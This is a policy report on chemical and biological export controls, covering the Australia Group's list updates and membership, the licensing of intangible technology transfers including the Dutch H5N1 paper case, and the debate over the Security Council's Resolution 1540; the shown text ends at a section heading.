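Peptide synthesizers took longer to control. Drug researchers widely use these machines to make peptides, which are chains of the same building blocks as proteins. The Bureau of Industry and Security feared that faster and more capable models could help produce listed toxins, and it asked for public comment in September 2022. Some companies answered that a control would hurt American technological leadership without doing much to limit biological weapons, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chembio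 Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024). When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) formally proposed a control in April, nobody commented.

The Group reached consensus at its plenary in Paris from 3 to 7 June 2024 (Australia Group, 2024). The American rule, which took effect on 23 December 2024, covers automated machines above a set production scale. The bureau expected only about 40 licence applications a year.

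| Step | Synthesizer software | Peptide synthesizers |
|---|---|---|
| **First public US notice** | November 2020 | September 2022 |
| **Agreement in the Group** | May 2021, final in August 2021 | June 2024 |
| **US rule in force** | 5 October 2021 | 23 December 2024 |
| **From US notice to US rule** | 11 months | 27 months |
| **From final agreement to US rule** | One to two months | Six and a half months |

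Two cases are too few to establish a typical speed, and both timings start from a US notice, which must have followed earlier work inside the government. The software case was probably quicker because it added a narrow item to an existing entry. In the peptide case, most of the time passed before the Group agreed.

National law can be the slower step, though. The rule that brought in peptide synthesizers also implemented several older decisions. Members had been assessing toxic gas monitors by different criteria, so in February 2023 they agreed on a common definition of the detection limit. This clarification took 22 months to reach American regulations. The same rule added a precursor useful in making some of the chemicals that members had listed in February 2020. Members did not agree to control the precursor until June 2023, more than three years later, and national laws still had to be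 changed after that.

Other members update their control lists on their own timetables. On 8 September 2025, 15 months after the Paris plenary on peptide synthesizers, the European Commission adopted changes to the EU's dual-use list to reflect recent decisions by the Australia Group and similar groups (Helder, 2025, *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*). Australia, the Group's permanent chair, did not replace its 2021 national list until 2024 (Australian Government, 2024). During such intervals, a product can need a licence in one member country but not in another, unless a catch-all control applies.

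Brockmann finds that the Australia Group has been the most consistent of the supplier groups in agreeing changes to its lists. It is the only one without Russia as a member, which makes consensus easier. Critics often say the supplier groups are too slow to respond to new technology. Brockmann reports several possible reasons, including infrequent meetings, the consensus rule and a lack of high-level political support.

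Some delay is also reasonable. When a technology is still changing quickly, nobody may know which measurement separates the dangerous machines from the rest, and a bad definition could burden researchers for years. Many governments prefer to consult the companies and laboratories involved first and rely on catch-all controls in the meantime. This seems sensible for equipment that a few known manufacturers sell, but it is riskier when there are many suppliers or they do not know their customers.

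### Members, adherents and countries that copy the lists

The Group's members are the European Union and 42 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Argentina, Mexico, India and most of Europe. Membership reached 30 countries in 1996 and rose again as the European Union expanded, but since Croatia's entry in 2007 only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation, notes that China, Russia, Brazil, Iran and North Korea remain outside the Group.

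A country that wants to join the Australia Group must belong to both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions. It must also make, export or trans-ship listed items, control everything on the common lists, and be willing to punish violations. The group allows no exceptions to these criteria, and a country that meets them all can still fail to win the unanimous consent it needs.

Since 2014, countries have had the less demanding option of becoming "adherents". To do so, a country notifies the chair that it will follow the Guidelines and the common control lists on its own initiative. Members neither vote on this declaration nor verify it. Kazakhstan became the first adherent in 2015. The second, Albania, followed on 20 May 2025, as the Australia Group (2025) announced at its anniversary plenary, and Montenegro became the third later that year. Chile said in 2022 that it intended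 to adhere but had sent no formal notification by mid-2025.

The benefits of adherence are modest. Kazakhstan has received briefings on list changes, invitations to outreach meetings and offers of help. Adherents have no vote and no automatic route to membership. Brockmann suggests some governments see the status as second-class. Other governments believe their existing rules on treaty chemicals and laboratory safety are enough.

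Far more states use the Australia Group's lists than formally adhere to them. Brockmann finds that most states that have introduced export controls since Resolution 1540 use some version of the lists. Some consult them when writing their own, while others adopt the EU's dual-use list, which combines the Australia Group's entries with those of the other supplier groups. The Philippines and Singapore, which are neither members nor adherents, have built advanced control systems that include the Australia Group's lists.

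The Australia Group's lists and Guidelines are public, so any country can copy them, but members' exchanges about refused exports and suspicious buyers are confidential. A licensing officer in Singapore, which is not a member, can know exactly which fermenters need a licence without knowing that a European government has just refused one for the same customer. The no-undercut policy does not apply to Singapore either. Members can warn an outside government informally, but the Guidelines do not require them to. The lack of shared information is a serious limitation because a buyer's record is often more revealing than a machine's specifications.

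The United States maintains an informal handbook that explains the entries on the lists, but as of mid-2025 the Australia Group had published no guidance on particular problems of implementation. The groups for nuclear goods and for conventional arms had published a good deal, and Brockmann recommends that the Australia Group do the same. This would be an inexpensive way to help countries that already use its lists.

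### The June 2026 plenary

At its latest plenary, in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026, the Australia Group reported updates to the common control lists "in response to the changing threat landscape". The chair's statement did not list the updated items. The chemical equipment list and the list of human and animal pathogens are both dated March 2026, so members had evidently agreed on some changes before the plenary.

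The members also renewed a call for strict controls on exports of chloropicrin, a choking agent that Russia has allegedly used against Ukraine. Chloropicrin is in Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention but not in the October 2025 edition of the Group's precursor list, so a country that copied only that list would miss it. Members also discussed proliferation concerns about Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the risks and benefits of new technologies, including artificial intelligence.

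Licensing officials and investigators exchanged case studies on enforcement and compared their methods. This is a regular part of the Group's work, and its enforcement meetings bring together customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers. The statement gave no figures for refused licences, seizures or prosecutions, so outsiders cannot tell from it how strictly members apply the rules. It highlighted the need for effective controls on intangible transfers.

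## When does passing on knowledge count as an export?

In June 2002, at their annual meeting in Paris, the members of the Australia Group agreed for the first time to control intangible transfers of information and knowledge that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures, June 6* (2002) reproduces the list of six new measures that includes this decision. The members also extended their controls to the technology that goes with dual-use biological equipment. Both decisions were necessary, because requiring a licence to export a blueprint achieves little if the requirement doesn't cover sending it by email.

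### Definitions and exemptions

The October 2025 edition of the Australia Group's biological equipment list defines technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This includes technical data, meaning recorded information such as blueprints, formulae, specifications and manuals. It also includes technical assistance, such as instruction, training, consulting and working knowledge, even when people share it only by talking.

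"Development" covers everything from design research to pilot production, and "use" everything from installation to overhaul. The controls still exclude most scientific information, because they cover only information that is specific and "directly associated with" a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment. Design drawings for a listed fermenter would meet both conditions, while a lecture on how bacteria grow would usually meet neither.

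The Australia Group defines an export as the actual shipment or transmission of a controlled item out of the country, including the transmission of technology by electronic media, fax or telephone. The definition depends on where the information goes, not on the sender's motive or the recipient's nationality. But the Group's controls on technology apply only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so a member whose laws strongly protect speech or teaching can control less than the definitions suggest.

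The Group exempts information in the public domain, which means technology that is already available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a textbook sold in bookshops qualifies.

Basic scientific research is also exempt. The Group defines it as work done principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* traces this wording to the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's handbook for measuring research spending. Scientists who may face prosecution need a clearer definition than statisticians, who can tolerate a few projects in the wrong category.

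The last exemption covers the minimum information necessary for a patent application. Without it, an inventor might need an export licence to apply for a patent in another country.

### An email, a phone call, a visit and an article

Suppose a company in a member country makes a 50-litre fermenter, which is on the list, and emails a firm abroad a manual for manufacturing it. The manual is technical data for producing a listed item, and the email transmits it out of the country. If the manual is confidential, none of the exemptions applies, and the company needs a licence.

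The export licence for a machine, such as a fermenter, also covers the minimum technology that the same customer needs to install, run, maintain and repair it, including the operating manual. The Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means* (2005), a note agreed by officials from the member states, compares this to the booklet that comes with a washing machine. If the exporter later upgrades the fermenter and writes a substantially different handbook, it may need a new licence.

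Now suppose one of the company's engineers explains the manufacturing process to the foreign firm by telephone. The Group's definitions cover this too, because they include oral technical assistance and exports by telephone. Under the EU regulation in force in 2005, however, a call counted only if the caller read out the relevant part of a document or described it closely enough to have much the same effect, so an engineer speaking from memory might not have needed a licence. The note suggested reconsidering this limit, and the current EU regulation no longer requires a document.

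The answer is less clear if the foreign firm sends an engineer to the factory for a week of training. The training is technical assistance, but nothing leaves the country during it. If she flies home with a controlled manual on her laptop, the manual has left the country, but the Group's definition does not specify whether what she remembers has also been exported. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. However, the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* states that a transfer that takes place solely in the UK is not an export, whatever the visitor's nationality.

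A manuscript about a listed pathogen may contain controlled technology, and sending it to a foreign journal transmits that technology abroad. The public-domain exemption covers only information that is already public, so an intention to publish is not enough. Under the British guidance, a researcher who sends controlled work overseas for peer review therefore needs a licence. The requirement ends once the article is published.

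The public-domain exemption therefore protects people who share a published article, but not the author who first submits it. The author has to rely on the exemption for basic research. The British guidance is stricter than the Group's definition because it requires that the work be done "solely", not just "principally", to gain new knowledge. But it also treats a plan to produce only a peer-reviewed article as a sign that research is basic, so a British virologist could find support in it both for and against claiming the exemption.

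### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets as a model for human influenza. H5N1 rarely spread between people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died.

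Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked with teams in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted a similar study to *Nature*. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to assess both. The board first recommended publishing the main findings without the details that might help someone misuse them.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a group of experts, including both scientists. The group decided that removing details was not workable and urged full publication. They thought the findings could improve the monitoring of bird flu and help with vaccines. They also discussed giving the sensitive parts only to people with a legitimate need, but concluded that setting up such a system would take time. In March the American board reversed its position after reviewing revised manuscripts, and voted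 12 to 6 to support communicating Fouchier's paper with some further clarifications.

The Dutch government instead turned to export control law. Many officials wanted to block the paper but had no legal means to do so, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, and export control at least allowed them to assess the risks first. In a letter printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), ministers later admitted to parliament that there was no policy or detailed rules for dual-use research at any stage, from the application to publication.

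The licensing authority told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send the manuscript to the United States. He resisted at first, although exporting it without one carried a penalty of up to six years in prison. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later. *Science* published the paper in June. Expert panels had already spent months on the paper, so three days is a poor guide to how long such decisions normally take.

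#### The 2013 judgment

Erasmus took the government to court as a matter of principle. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to require a licence. Both sides accepted that the EU's control list covered H5N1 and related technology. They disagreed about whether the exemptions for basic research and the public domain applied.

The researchers argued that their work was basic research because they wanted to understand the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. They also said that their methods had been in the scientific literature for years and that scientists had identified the relevant mutations after earlier pandemics. The government replied that individual experiments had practical objectives, even if the project's overall aim was basic research. It added that known methods could still produce new results, and that the journals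 would hardly have accepted the work if its results had not been new.

The court interpreted the exemptions narrowly because the main purpose of the EU regulation was to prevent proliferation. It cited Resolution 1540 among the commitments behind that purpose. The court considered showing how a flu strain could become transmissible between mammals to be a practical goal. It also found that the information was not in the public domain, because the team's choices had led to entirely new results. The judges accepted that licensing could delay publication or restrict access to some findings, but they gave priority to monitoring sensitive work. They rejected the argument that no other EU country would have demanded a licence, calling it hypothetical.

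The court's reasoning about the public domain was sound, since using public tools to obtain a new result does not make the result public. Its view of basic research is harder to defend, because nearly every experiment has some immediate practical objective, such as getting a virus to grow under certain conditions. If such an objective is enough to make research applied, the exemption for basic research covers very little laboratory biology.

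Fouchier was "stunned" by the verdict, as DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported, and an appeal followed.

#### The 2015 appeal

In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam rejected the appeal and annulled the 2013 judgment. It did not decide whether the government had been entitled to require a licence. The court reasoned that Fouchier had received unconditional permission to publish, so a ruling in his favour could not leave him better off. In its view, he had suffered no loss apart from legal fees, and a wish to settle the rules for future cases was not enough to justify a ruling. It concluded that the ministry should not have accepted his original objection and that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case.

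There is therefore no standing Dutch judgment on whether the work was basic or applied, or on whether a scientific paper can require an export licence. Neither court considered what would have happened if Fouchier had chosen an EU journal. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, told The Trench that formally a paper in an EU journal should not need a licence. But an online journal can reach the rest of the world within minutes. The same difficulty applies to conference talks, and Fouchier had announced his first results in one.

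Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist could still bring a test case, either after being refused a licence or before applying for one. Most people involved believed that the old rules continued to apply in the meantime. The Dutch government told a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in August 2015 that the legal process had vindicated its approach. This overstated the outcome, since the appeal court had just annulled the only judgment in the government's favour.

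### Open science and the government's reply

Virologists worried most about the government applying the same rule to everyone. The European Society for Virology wrote to the president of the European Commission that the free exchange of scientific information served human and animal health. It estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 manuscripts a year on listed pathogens. Officials would have to read all of them, and a delay could matter greatly if a paper contained data about a current outbreak.

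Many Dutch scientists were also surprised, because Fouchier had followed the rules for laboratory safety and had even advised on the national code of conduct for biosecurity. The president of the Royal Academy reacted so strongly to what scientists saw as censorship that he and other members later regretted the tone. Van der Bruggen noticed that Fouchier called the work fundamental in the licence dispute but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Both descriptions can be true, but the second weakened the researchers' argument by making it easier for the government to point to a practical aim.

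The government's main answer was that a licence requirement is not a ban. In *Het stilleggen van Nederlands grieponderzoek* (2015), a written exchange between the member of parliament Ziengs and the health minister, Schippers, the minister pointed out that nuclear researchers had long worked with limits on publishing their methods, and that results in their field were still available. She conceded that a biological attack was not very likely, partly because an effective weapon is technically very hard to make. But the consequences could be very large, so she thought it reasonable to weigh the risks before publication. She also said the appeal ruling left the export control system in place.

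The minister was right that a licence need not prevent publication, but licensing is poorly suited to articles. When the fermenter company applies to export a machine, officials can investigate the buyer and ask for assurances that nobody will pass the machine on. A published article has no identifiable end user and no one can retrieve it afterwards, so officials can only decide whether the whole world may read it. Charatsis suggests that the Dutch authorities really wanted time to evaluate the paper, which the licence requirement gave them.

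It also came very late, after the virus had been created and Fouchier had announced what his team had done. The Royal Academy had advised setting up a permanent commission that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards, since results can surprise researchers. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent and that dual-use research involved more than exports.

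The United States avoided most of this argument because its exemption is broader. American export rules exempt "fundamental research", which, as Charatsis explains, includes both basic and applied research if scientists ordinarily publish the results and share them widely. A practical aim alone would not have brought Fouchier's paper under those rules. The US government relied on its advisory board, and in October 2014 it paused federal funding for some experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or deadly. Unlike export controls, funding conditions can stop an experiment before it produces dangerous results, but they do not bind a laboratory that pays for its own work.

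### Cloud storage, remote access and technical assistance

The EU, Britain and the United States agree that a company exports its fermenter drawings when it gives a foreign customer access to them. They differ more on whether storing the drawings on a server abroad is an export if only the company's staff at home can open them, and on how to treat help that involves no documents.

| | EU | United Kingdom | United States |
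|---|---|---|---|
| **Storing technology on a foreign server** | No general exemption; the answer depends on who outside the EU has access | Generally not an export if nobody abroad can open it | Not an export if it stays encrypted end to end, meets a security standard and is not deliberately stored in certain countries |
| **Opening a company file while abroad** | An export | An export, even if the employee shares it with nobody | An export, though an exception often covers a US company's travelling staff |
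| **Technical assistance** | Needs a licence if the authorities warn that listed items may be for weapons; a provider who knows of such a use must tell them | Controls apply when the purpose is weapons of mass destruction | Americans anywhere need a licence for knowingly supporting a chemical or biological weapons programme |

The EU's current dual-use regulation, 2021/821, defines an export to include "making available in an electronic form" to people outside the EU, according to the text published by EU Monitor. In 2005 officials still disagreed about whether making a file available was the same as transmitting it. They had worked out that, if it was, a company would need a licence before saving a file to an internal network where colleagues abroad could open everything. If each colleague needed individual permission to open files, the company could save the file first and apply for a licence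 before granting access.

British guidance does not require a licence for uploading controlled technology to cloud storage, according to the law firm Fieldfisher. A guide by Global Sanctions adds the condition that the storage must securely prevent access from outside the country, for example through encryption and identity checks. For email, whether a licence is needed depends on where the intended recipient is, so a company that automatically forwards messages to staff overseas needs a way to block controlled attachments. A recorded presentation that shows controlled technology needs a licence if people abroad watch it.

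The American rule depends heavily on encryption, because nobody gains knowledge from a file they cannot read. But a person who hands over the password, knowing that this will release the technology, needs the same permission as for sending the technology itself. The American approach gives companies a fairly clear technical test, while the European one leaves more to national authorities.

People can also use software without receiving a copy. In British practice, letting a foreign customer run a program over the internet is generally not an export as long as no executable software is transferred. This distinction also matters for AI chatbots.

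In all three systems, controls on technical assistance depend more on the purpose of the help, which partly closes the gap in the case of the visiting engineer. The EU rules can apply when a company trains a resident of another country who is temporarily in the EU. *Export controls*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, explains that Britain's weapons controls also cover transfers of technology within the country. A British company can therefore train most foreign visitors without an export licence, but not one it knows is working for a weapons programme.

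Like the Australia Group's catch-all control, these purpose-based rules can reach knowledge that is not on any list.

### Enforcement without a border

Customs officers can check the contents of a crate against its licence, but when an engineer emails a drawing or explains it in a video call, there is no shipment or carrier to inspect, and the transfer is over within seconds. The Council of the European Union's 2005 note concluded that customs could not control such transfers at the border. Some member states can intercept communications when they suspect a crime, but they need legal authority to do so and cannot read every company's email.

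According to the note, authorities would do most of their enforcement after the transfer, and the most successful cases had often begun with a tip about illegal activity. This is plausible, since a colleague is much more likely than an outside inspector to know that someone has sent the wrong file. Because detection often depends on such tips, the number of known cases is a poor guide to how many transfers go unnoticed.

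#### Records and audits

Authorities depend largely on exporters to police themselves. A company with an internal compliance programme decides who is responsible for export controls, trains its engineers and checks transfers before they happen. Under the EU rules of 2005, exporters had to keep records for at least three years. The records had to identify the technology, the recipient and the start and end dates of the transfers, but exporters did not need to save every related email.

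Auditors can compare those records with the company's other activities. If a company sells controlled machines and regularly sends technicians abroad to install them, it probably transfers technology as well. An auditor might read service contracts and travel reports, examine server logs with a computer specialist's help, and ask an engineer what she does before emailing a drawing. This requires legal powers to enter the premises, demand information and search the company's network.

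Such checks are best at finding careless mistakes by companies that want to obey the law. An employee who deliberately passes on a secret in conversation will not record it in the log. Audits can still make deliberate leaks harder, because a company that knows where its sensitive files are and who can open them has fewer people who could leak them.

Universities are harder to supervise than companies. A company usually agrees in a contract what it will supply, which gives its export manager a chance to check. Researchers share drafts and data more informally, often with people in several countries, and may not think of themselves as exporters. In its recommendation on compliance programmes for research organisations, available on EUR-Lex, the EU calls for commitment from senior management, staff training, screening procedures and regular reviews. Under the British guidance, universities should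 look into foreign partners before agreeing to collaborate, using sanctions lists, news reports and internet searches.

#### Screening people

Governments can also check people before they gain access to sensitive knowledge. In Britain, some foreign students and researchers need an Academic Technology Approval Scheme certificate before they can study certain subjects. Unlike British export controls, the scheme considers nationality, so it covers some teaching that those controls leave out. In the Netherlands, students and researchers in certain fields need an exemption from what the government calls a "knowledge embargo". They apply to the education ministry, as the Government of the Netherlands' *How do I apply for an exemption from the knowledge embargo?* explains.

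Screening happens while the government can still refuse an applicant, which is an advantage over an audit. But officials have to predict what someone will do with an education that may last years, and they usually know little beyond what is in the application form and supporting documents. A student may also change subject or employer after the check. Refusing many honest applicants would damage the universities the policy is meant to protect, so screening makes most sense for a small number of fields.

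#### Outreach to universities

These rules do not help much if researchers do not know about them. On 12 and 13 May 2026, Germany's export licensing office and the UN's disarmament office held a conference for universities in Tirana, Albania. It was the first event in southeastern Europe under the Erlangen Initiative, which tries to involve academics in carrying out Resolution 1540. Researchers from the region described their experience with export controls and discussed how far universities could regulate themselves, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

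The Asian Export Control Seminar in Tokyo, which brought together officials from 29 countries in February, also covered intangible transfers. In June, scholars discussed them at a symposium organised by the University of Warwick, along with artificial intelligence and services used remotely. UNODA describes these meetings but gives no figures on whether universities have since applied for more licences or trained more staff.

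Albania's deputy defence minister, Blerina Abrazhda, acknowledged in Tirana that people in the region still did not understand export controls well enough, 22 years after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540.

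## Who may set these rules for everyone else?

When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, 176 of the UN's 191 members had no vote. Most of those 176 are also outside the Australia Group, although its members' export licensing rules affect what laboratories and factories in those countries can buy abroad. Governments have argued for decades about whether the Council may make general law, and about whether a group of suppliers may restrict trade that parties to the chemical and biological weapons conventions have promised to keep open.

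### The Charter and the precedent of 2001

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Before using them, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as economic sanctions, under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42.

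For half a century the Council used these powers in particular crises. Even in the 1990s, when it drew a border and created war crimes tribunals, it was dealing with specific conflicts, as Marschik (2005) notes in *The Security Council as World Legislator*. Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, named no country or group. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money, and it set no end date.

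The international lawyer Stefan Talmon points out in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) that several provisions of Resolution 1373 were almost identical to those of a treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet entered into force. Governments that had not ratified the treaty now had to do much of what it required. Talmon found that none of the 37 states that discussed the resolution in January 2002, nor the Palestinian observer, objected to the Council making law for the rest of the world.

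### What states objected to in April 2004

Resolution 1540 did not follow a recent attack, and this time states objected before the vote. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, made the fullest case against the draft at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). Its ambassador, Munir Akram, doubted that the Council had the right to prescribe laws to national parliaments. He said the existing treaties already required most of the legislation, and that other states could improve them by negotiating as equals. In his view, the danger of terrorists getting these weapons might be real but was not imminent, so it was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. He also thought a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation.

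Akram's most practical fear was that someone would use the resolution to justify force. The draft invoked Chapter VII and spoke of the need "to combat by all means". He had reason to worry, because a year earlier the United States and Britain had cited old Council resolutions as their authority to invade Iraq. Pakistan also had its own interests, and when the Security Council voted, Akram said that some of its concerns were specific to its position as a nuclear-armed state.

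India accepted that a treaty could take years, but objected that the Council was taking on ever wider powers to legislate and now wanted both to define the rules and to check compliance with them. "But who will monitor the monitors?" its delegate asked. India also complained that the reports required by Resolution 1373 had produced a lot of bureaucracy and few results. Indonesia went further and argued that states can only take on legal obligations voluntarily.

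At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Egypt said that the Charter lets the Council monitor compliance with existing law but not write new law. Mexico worried that if the Council wrote law here, it would set a precedent for other new issues on the world's agenda.

Many supporters had doubts as well. Algeria endorsed the draft's aim but said that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate, so the resolution had to be an exception. Switzerland wanted the rules to be provisional and open to review, and New Zealand called them a "stopgap". Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, hoped that the resolution would eventually lead to a negotiated treaty.

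### What the sponsors answered, and what they changed

Britain replied that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. It refused to let urgent controls wait for negotiations that might fail, though it did not rule out a later treaty. The sponsors also promised repeatedly that the resolution would not authorise force.

Brazil and Algeria, which spoke before Britain, had asked why the draft needed Chapter VII at all, since Article 25 already obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. They suggested that if the sponsors insisted on Chapter VII, they could apply it to the first three paragraphs only. Their legal point was good, since the International Court of Justice had said in 1971 that Article 25 is not confined to decisions under Chapter VII. Spain answered that citing Chapter VII would leave no doubt that the resolution was binding and would send a strong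 political message. France added that the citation recorded the Council's finding of a threat to peace.

| What states asked for | What the final text contains |
|---|---|
| **Disarmament** | A preamble passage reaffirming arms control and disarmament obligations |
| **Protection for existing treaties** | Paragraph 5, and wording that limits some treaty references to the parties |
| **No new power to stop ships** | No such power; the sponsors removed the passage at China's request |
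| **More than six months for the committee** | Two years |
| **A right to peaceful trade in the operative text** | A preamble passage, and a mention in paragraph 8, which only urges |
| **Chapter VII dropped or limited** | Chapter VII for the whole resolution |
| **A treaty to follow** | No commitment |

The sponsors gave way mostly on reassurance and timing, but kept the three paragraphs that set out states' duties. This was enough for a unanimous vote partly because few governments opposed the duties themselves. Akram had told the open debate that Pakistan could readily carry out all three paragraphs. He objected to the Council's authority and to what it might do next.

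### Talmon's case and its critics

The Council's president that month, Germany's Gunter Pleuger, told journalists that the resolution was the "first major step towards having the Security Council legislate" for other UN members. Talmon quotes the remark and defends such legislation, within limits.

Talmon identifies international legislation by "the general and abstract character of the obligations imposed". By this standard, an order to freeze the assets of anyone who commits terrorist acts is legislation because it applies to an unlimited number of future cases, while an order to freeze the assets of Osama bin Laden and his associates is an ordinary sanction.

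The first main step in his legal argument is that a general danger, such as the spread of chemical weapons, can count as a "threat to the peace", because UN members have accepted a steadily broader meaning of the phrase. In January 1992 the Council's own members declared the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, and few objected. The second step is that the "measures" in Article 41 can include a duty to pass laws. The article lists various sanctions that these measures "may include", so the list is not complete. An appeal chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal read it the same way in 1995.

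Talmon also argues that if the Council can order states to freeze the money of everyone behind one attack, it can surely order them to freeze the money of everyone who carries out such attacks. He answers critics who call the Council unrepresentative by saying that the same body can authorise war, which needs at least as much democratic legitimacy as a rule about bank accounts. Others object that international law rests on consent, and he replies that states consented when they accepted Article 25.

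He concludes that the Council can only make rules that have a genuine link to international peace, so it could not fix the width of territorial waters for all states or regulate finance in general. Article 26 lets the Council draw up plans for regulating armaments, but these do not bind members. A resolution ordering all states to cut their armies would therefore be much harder to defend than one that keeps weapons from private groups.

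Other lawyers reject the first step of the argument, holding that Chapter VII covers only specific situations. *The Ultra Vires Character of Legislative Action by the Security Council* (Elberling, 2005) concludes that such action is ultra vires, meaning beyond the Council's legal powers. Critics also observe that a duty to write criminal laws looks much more like a treaty obligation than the sanctions listed in Article 41.

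The weak point in Talmon's case is the claim that a general rule is only the sum of many particular ones. A sanction against one government normally ends when the crisis does. But Talmon concedes that nobody can yet see an end to the struggle against terrorism or proliferation, so the general rule may last forever, and any permanent member can veto its repeal. It is not obvious that states which consented to emergency orders in 1945 also consented to permanent legislation.

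Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, takes a middle position, denying that the Council has acquired any power to legislate but still regarding Resolution 1540 as binding. In Wang's view, the Council misused a power it had rather than acting without one. Wang and Talmon therefore agree that governments must obey the resolution. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst reach the same conclusion by arguing that no court routinely reviews the Council's decisions, so states have to treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice rules otherwise.

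The disagreement matters more for future resolutions. Wang finds that the Council learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540 and has largely avoided this kind of law-making over the past decade. It did order states in 2014 and 2017 to act against people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, but general legislation has not become the habit that some delegations feared in 2004.

### Did urgency and a gap in the treaties justify the shortcut?

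The sponsors were right that treaties are slow. UN negotiators started work on a convention against nuclear terrorism in 1998 and finished in April 2005, a year after Resolution 1540. The convention covered only one of the three kinds of weapon, and states then had to join it one by one. Akram's own example, a verification protocol to strengthen the biological convention, also supports their argument. Countries had negotiated the protocol for years before the United States rejected it in 2001.

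But urgency does not explain why the sponsors consulted other states so little. According to Akram, the five permanent members spent five months negotiating the draft among themselves. Other states got four minutes each in the open debate, and the Council voted six days later. A few more weeks of consultation would have done little harm and might have produced the clearer definitions that South Africa, Peru and many others requested. South Africa pointed out that, without a list of controlled items, governments could reach different conclusions about what hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics had to do.

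Urgency also justifies a temporary rule better than a permanent one. The duties in Resolution 1540 have no end date, and 22 years later no treaty has replaced them. The Council is not solely to blame for this, since the resolution does not stop other states from negotiating one. Russia proposed a convention against chemical and biological terrorism in 2016, but the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva, never began negotiating it.

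Argentina denied that there was a legal vacuum, and the biological and chemical weapons conventions do require national measures. The most serious gap was that some states had not joined them. New Zealand welcomed the draft because it would restrain states that had deliberately stayed outside the treaties, while the United States assured these states that nobody would force them to adopt treaties they had not joined. The two statements are compatible, but barely. Resolution 1540 did not require a government outside the biological convention to give up its own weapons, but it did require that government to control the materials and forbid private persons to make such weapons, whether or not its parliament had agreed.

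On balance, the case for acting in 2004 seems good, because the duties were modest and most states already accepted their purpose. There is a much weaker case for the way the Council acted and for never revisiting the question. Still, the dispute had eased by February 2007. At an open debate that month, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role and Cuba still complained of ambiguous wording, but much of the discussion was about reporting and practical help, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

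### What the treaties promise about trade

The dispute over export controls has lasted longer, and it starts from the text of the two conventions. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives parties the right to "the fullest possible exchange" for peaceful purposes and commits them to facilitate it. They must also avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they carry out the convention. But Article III bans helping anyone to acquire biological weapons, so a government that exports a fermenter has to respect both articles.

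Under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, parties may not maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their treaty obligations and that would impede peaceful trade in chemicals. They must also review their national trade rules to make them consistent with the treaty's purpose.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest trade restrictions apply to countries outside it. Parties may not sell these countries chemicals from the first two schedules, and must obtain an end-use certificate for those in the third. This gives states a reason to join. Australia Group members also require licences for exports to countries that have joined the convention, accepted inspections and followed its rules. Critics ask what a state gains by accepting international inspections if foreign licensing officers can still block exports to it.

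The Group once seemed to accept part of this criticism. In August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the chemical convention, Australia's delegate Paul O'Sullivan promised on behalf of the Group's members that they would review their export measures once the convention was working, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied. The Group has since kept its chemical controls and added to them. Its members can say that they promised only to review the measures, not to remove them, and that Syria joined the convention in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards. But a government that gave up the option of chemical weapons expecting freer trade has some reason to feel misled.

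Members' main legal answer is that a state cannot keep its promise not to assist weapons programmes without checking its exports. This is a convincing defence of licensing in general, because "fullest possible" cannot mean that every sale must go through, but it is a less convincing defence of every refusal. If officials turn down an honest vaccine maker because they distrust its distributor, a party to the biological convention loses part of the exchange it was promised. The convention has no tribunal where that party could contest the decision, so the refusing government decides whether its own refusal was justified.

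### The objections of the Non-Aligned Movement and China

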